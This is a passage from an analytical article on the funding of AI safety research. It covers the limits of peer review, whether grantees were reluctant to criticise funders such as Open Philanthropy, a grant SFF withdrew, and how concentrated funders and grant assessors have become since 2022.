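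Many researchers think conference peer review is worse. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some use ChatGPT to write their reviews. LessWrong often produces detailed criticism within days, but most commenters there belong to the same community, so the faster feedback doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions.

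Grantmakers could pay for outside review, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI in 2016, but it takes a lot of work. One programme officer spent about 100 hours on that research. The same effort for each of Open Philanthropy's 47 AI risk awards in 2022 would have taken 4,700 hours, or more than two years of one person's working time. Reviewing only the largest awards would make more sense, since three grants made up 53 per cent of the money that year.

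### Whether grantees kept quiet

It is hard to tell how often grantees avoided criticising their main donor, because people who decide to keep quiet rarely announce it.

Some people who depended on Open Philanthropy's money did speak up. The Center for AI Safety received more than $11m from it, and Hendrycks has criticised grantmakers in public. Transformer published its long article on the field's insularity while Open Philanthropy was its main funder, and disclosed the connection. But those who spoke up may have had the least to lose. Hendrycks was already well known, while a student living on a $30,000 grant would have found it harder to recover from a rejection.

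Open Philanthropy eventually stopped supporting the Center for AI Safety. Its short description of the final grant does not explain why or suggest that criticism played a part. But when the largest funder does not explain such a decision, other grantees have to guess what might put their own funding at risk.

In October 2026 SFF openly withdrew a grant it had recommended for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, because it had since found public statements of his that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that he kept an earlier grant but will not receive the rest.

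SFF cited its values as the reason, and any donor may refuse to support someone whose views it finds offensive. The case is therefore poor evidence that funders punish criticism of themselves. It does show that a researcher can lose a grant over public statements, and a lost grant is harder to replace when there are fewer funders.

Testimony about companies is more specific. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review of research as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, and said it affected which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Both spoke anonymously to Transformer, so their accounts are hard to check. But they describe a formal procedure for approving papers, which Open Philanthropy's general support grants did not require.

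For many alignment researchers before 2023, the realistic alternatives to a grant were working at an AI company or leaving the field. A grant from Open Philanthropy may have made a researcher careful about criticising Open Philanthropy, but it left them free to criticise OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is a more serious concern, because it gave Open Philanthropy a reason to be careful about criticising OpenAI.

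### Concentration since 2022

The 2024 figures come from a table McAleese compiled in the comments on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from Manifund's list of funders.

| Year | Open Philanthropy's share | HHI | Equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 57% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 2025 | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2026 (expected) | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |

McAleese included a government programme and grants from OpenAI, while Manifund's list leaves out government money and includes several private funders that McAleese did not count. The rise in 2025 is therefore partly due to the change of source, but Open Philanthropy's own giving also grew very quickly, reaching $409m of the $566m that Manifund counted that year.

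Coefficient Giving expects to give about $1bn in 2026. Funding should still become less concentrated, because other funders are growing even faster. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, expects to direct $200m, up from $60m in 2025. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies, plans to give about $100m.

The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects it to give $250m, but by 1 November it had not published a list of its AI grants. In June it had said only that it was finalising more than $130m. If it gives only $130m, the equivalent number for 2026 falls from 3.0 to 2.8. Its money comes from a company whose products many safety researchers study.

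Some of the funders share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz is paying for $29m of the $63m that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. He has also promised about $5m to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses a version of SFF's process. Counting these gifts with Coefficient Giving's money reduces the equivalent number to 2.9.

The people who choose the grants overlap too. The Long-Term Future Fund announced in August 2026 that it was closing, and is spending most of its remaining $2.8m through Lightcone Commons. Lightcone Commons has 15 assessors, including Oliver Habryka, who helped design SFF's process, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. SFF has asked nine organisations for advice on disputed grants. Two of the four it has named, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and FAR AI, have received its money. Grantees are again helping to judge who else gets a grant, although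 the advice is not binding and both organisations know the subject well.

Grantmaking staff are about as concentrated as the money. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI safety grantmaking, out of about 140 across all the funders Manifund lists. Finding and checking grants takes time, so smaller funders may still rely on Coefficient Giving's advice even when they have their own money.

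Coefficient Giving says that many of the best organisations now want only a minority of their funding to come from Good Ventures. If an organisation sets the limit at half, each dollar from another donor allows it to accept one more from Good Ventures. This rewards outside donors, but a large organisation may struggle to find enough of them. Coefficient Giving has promised Redwood more than $70m over two years, so Redwood would need more than $35m a year from other sources to keep that below half of its income. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts SFF's total grants in 2025 at $34.3m, about $29m of it for AI.
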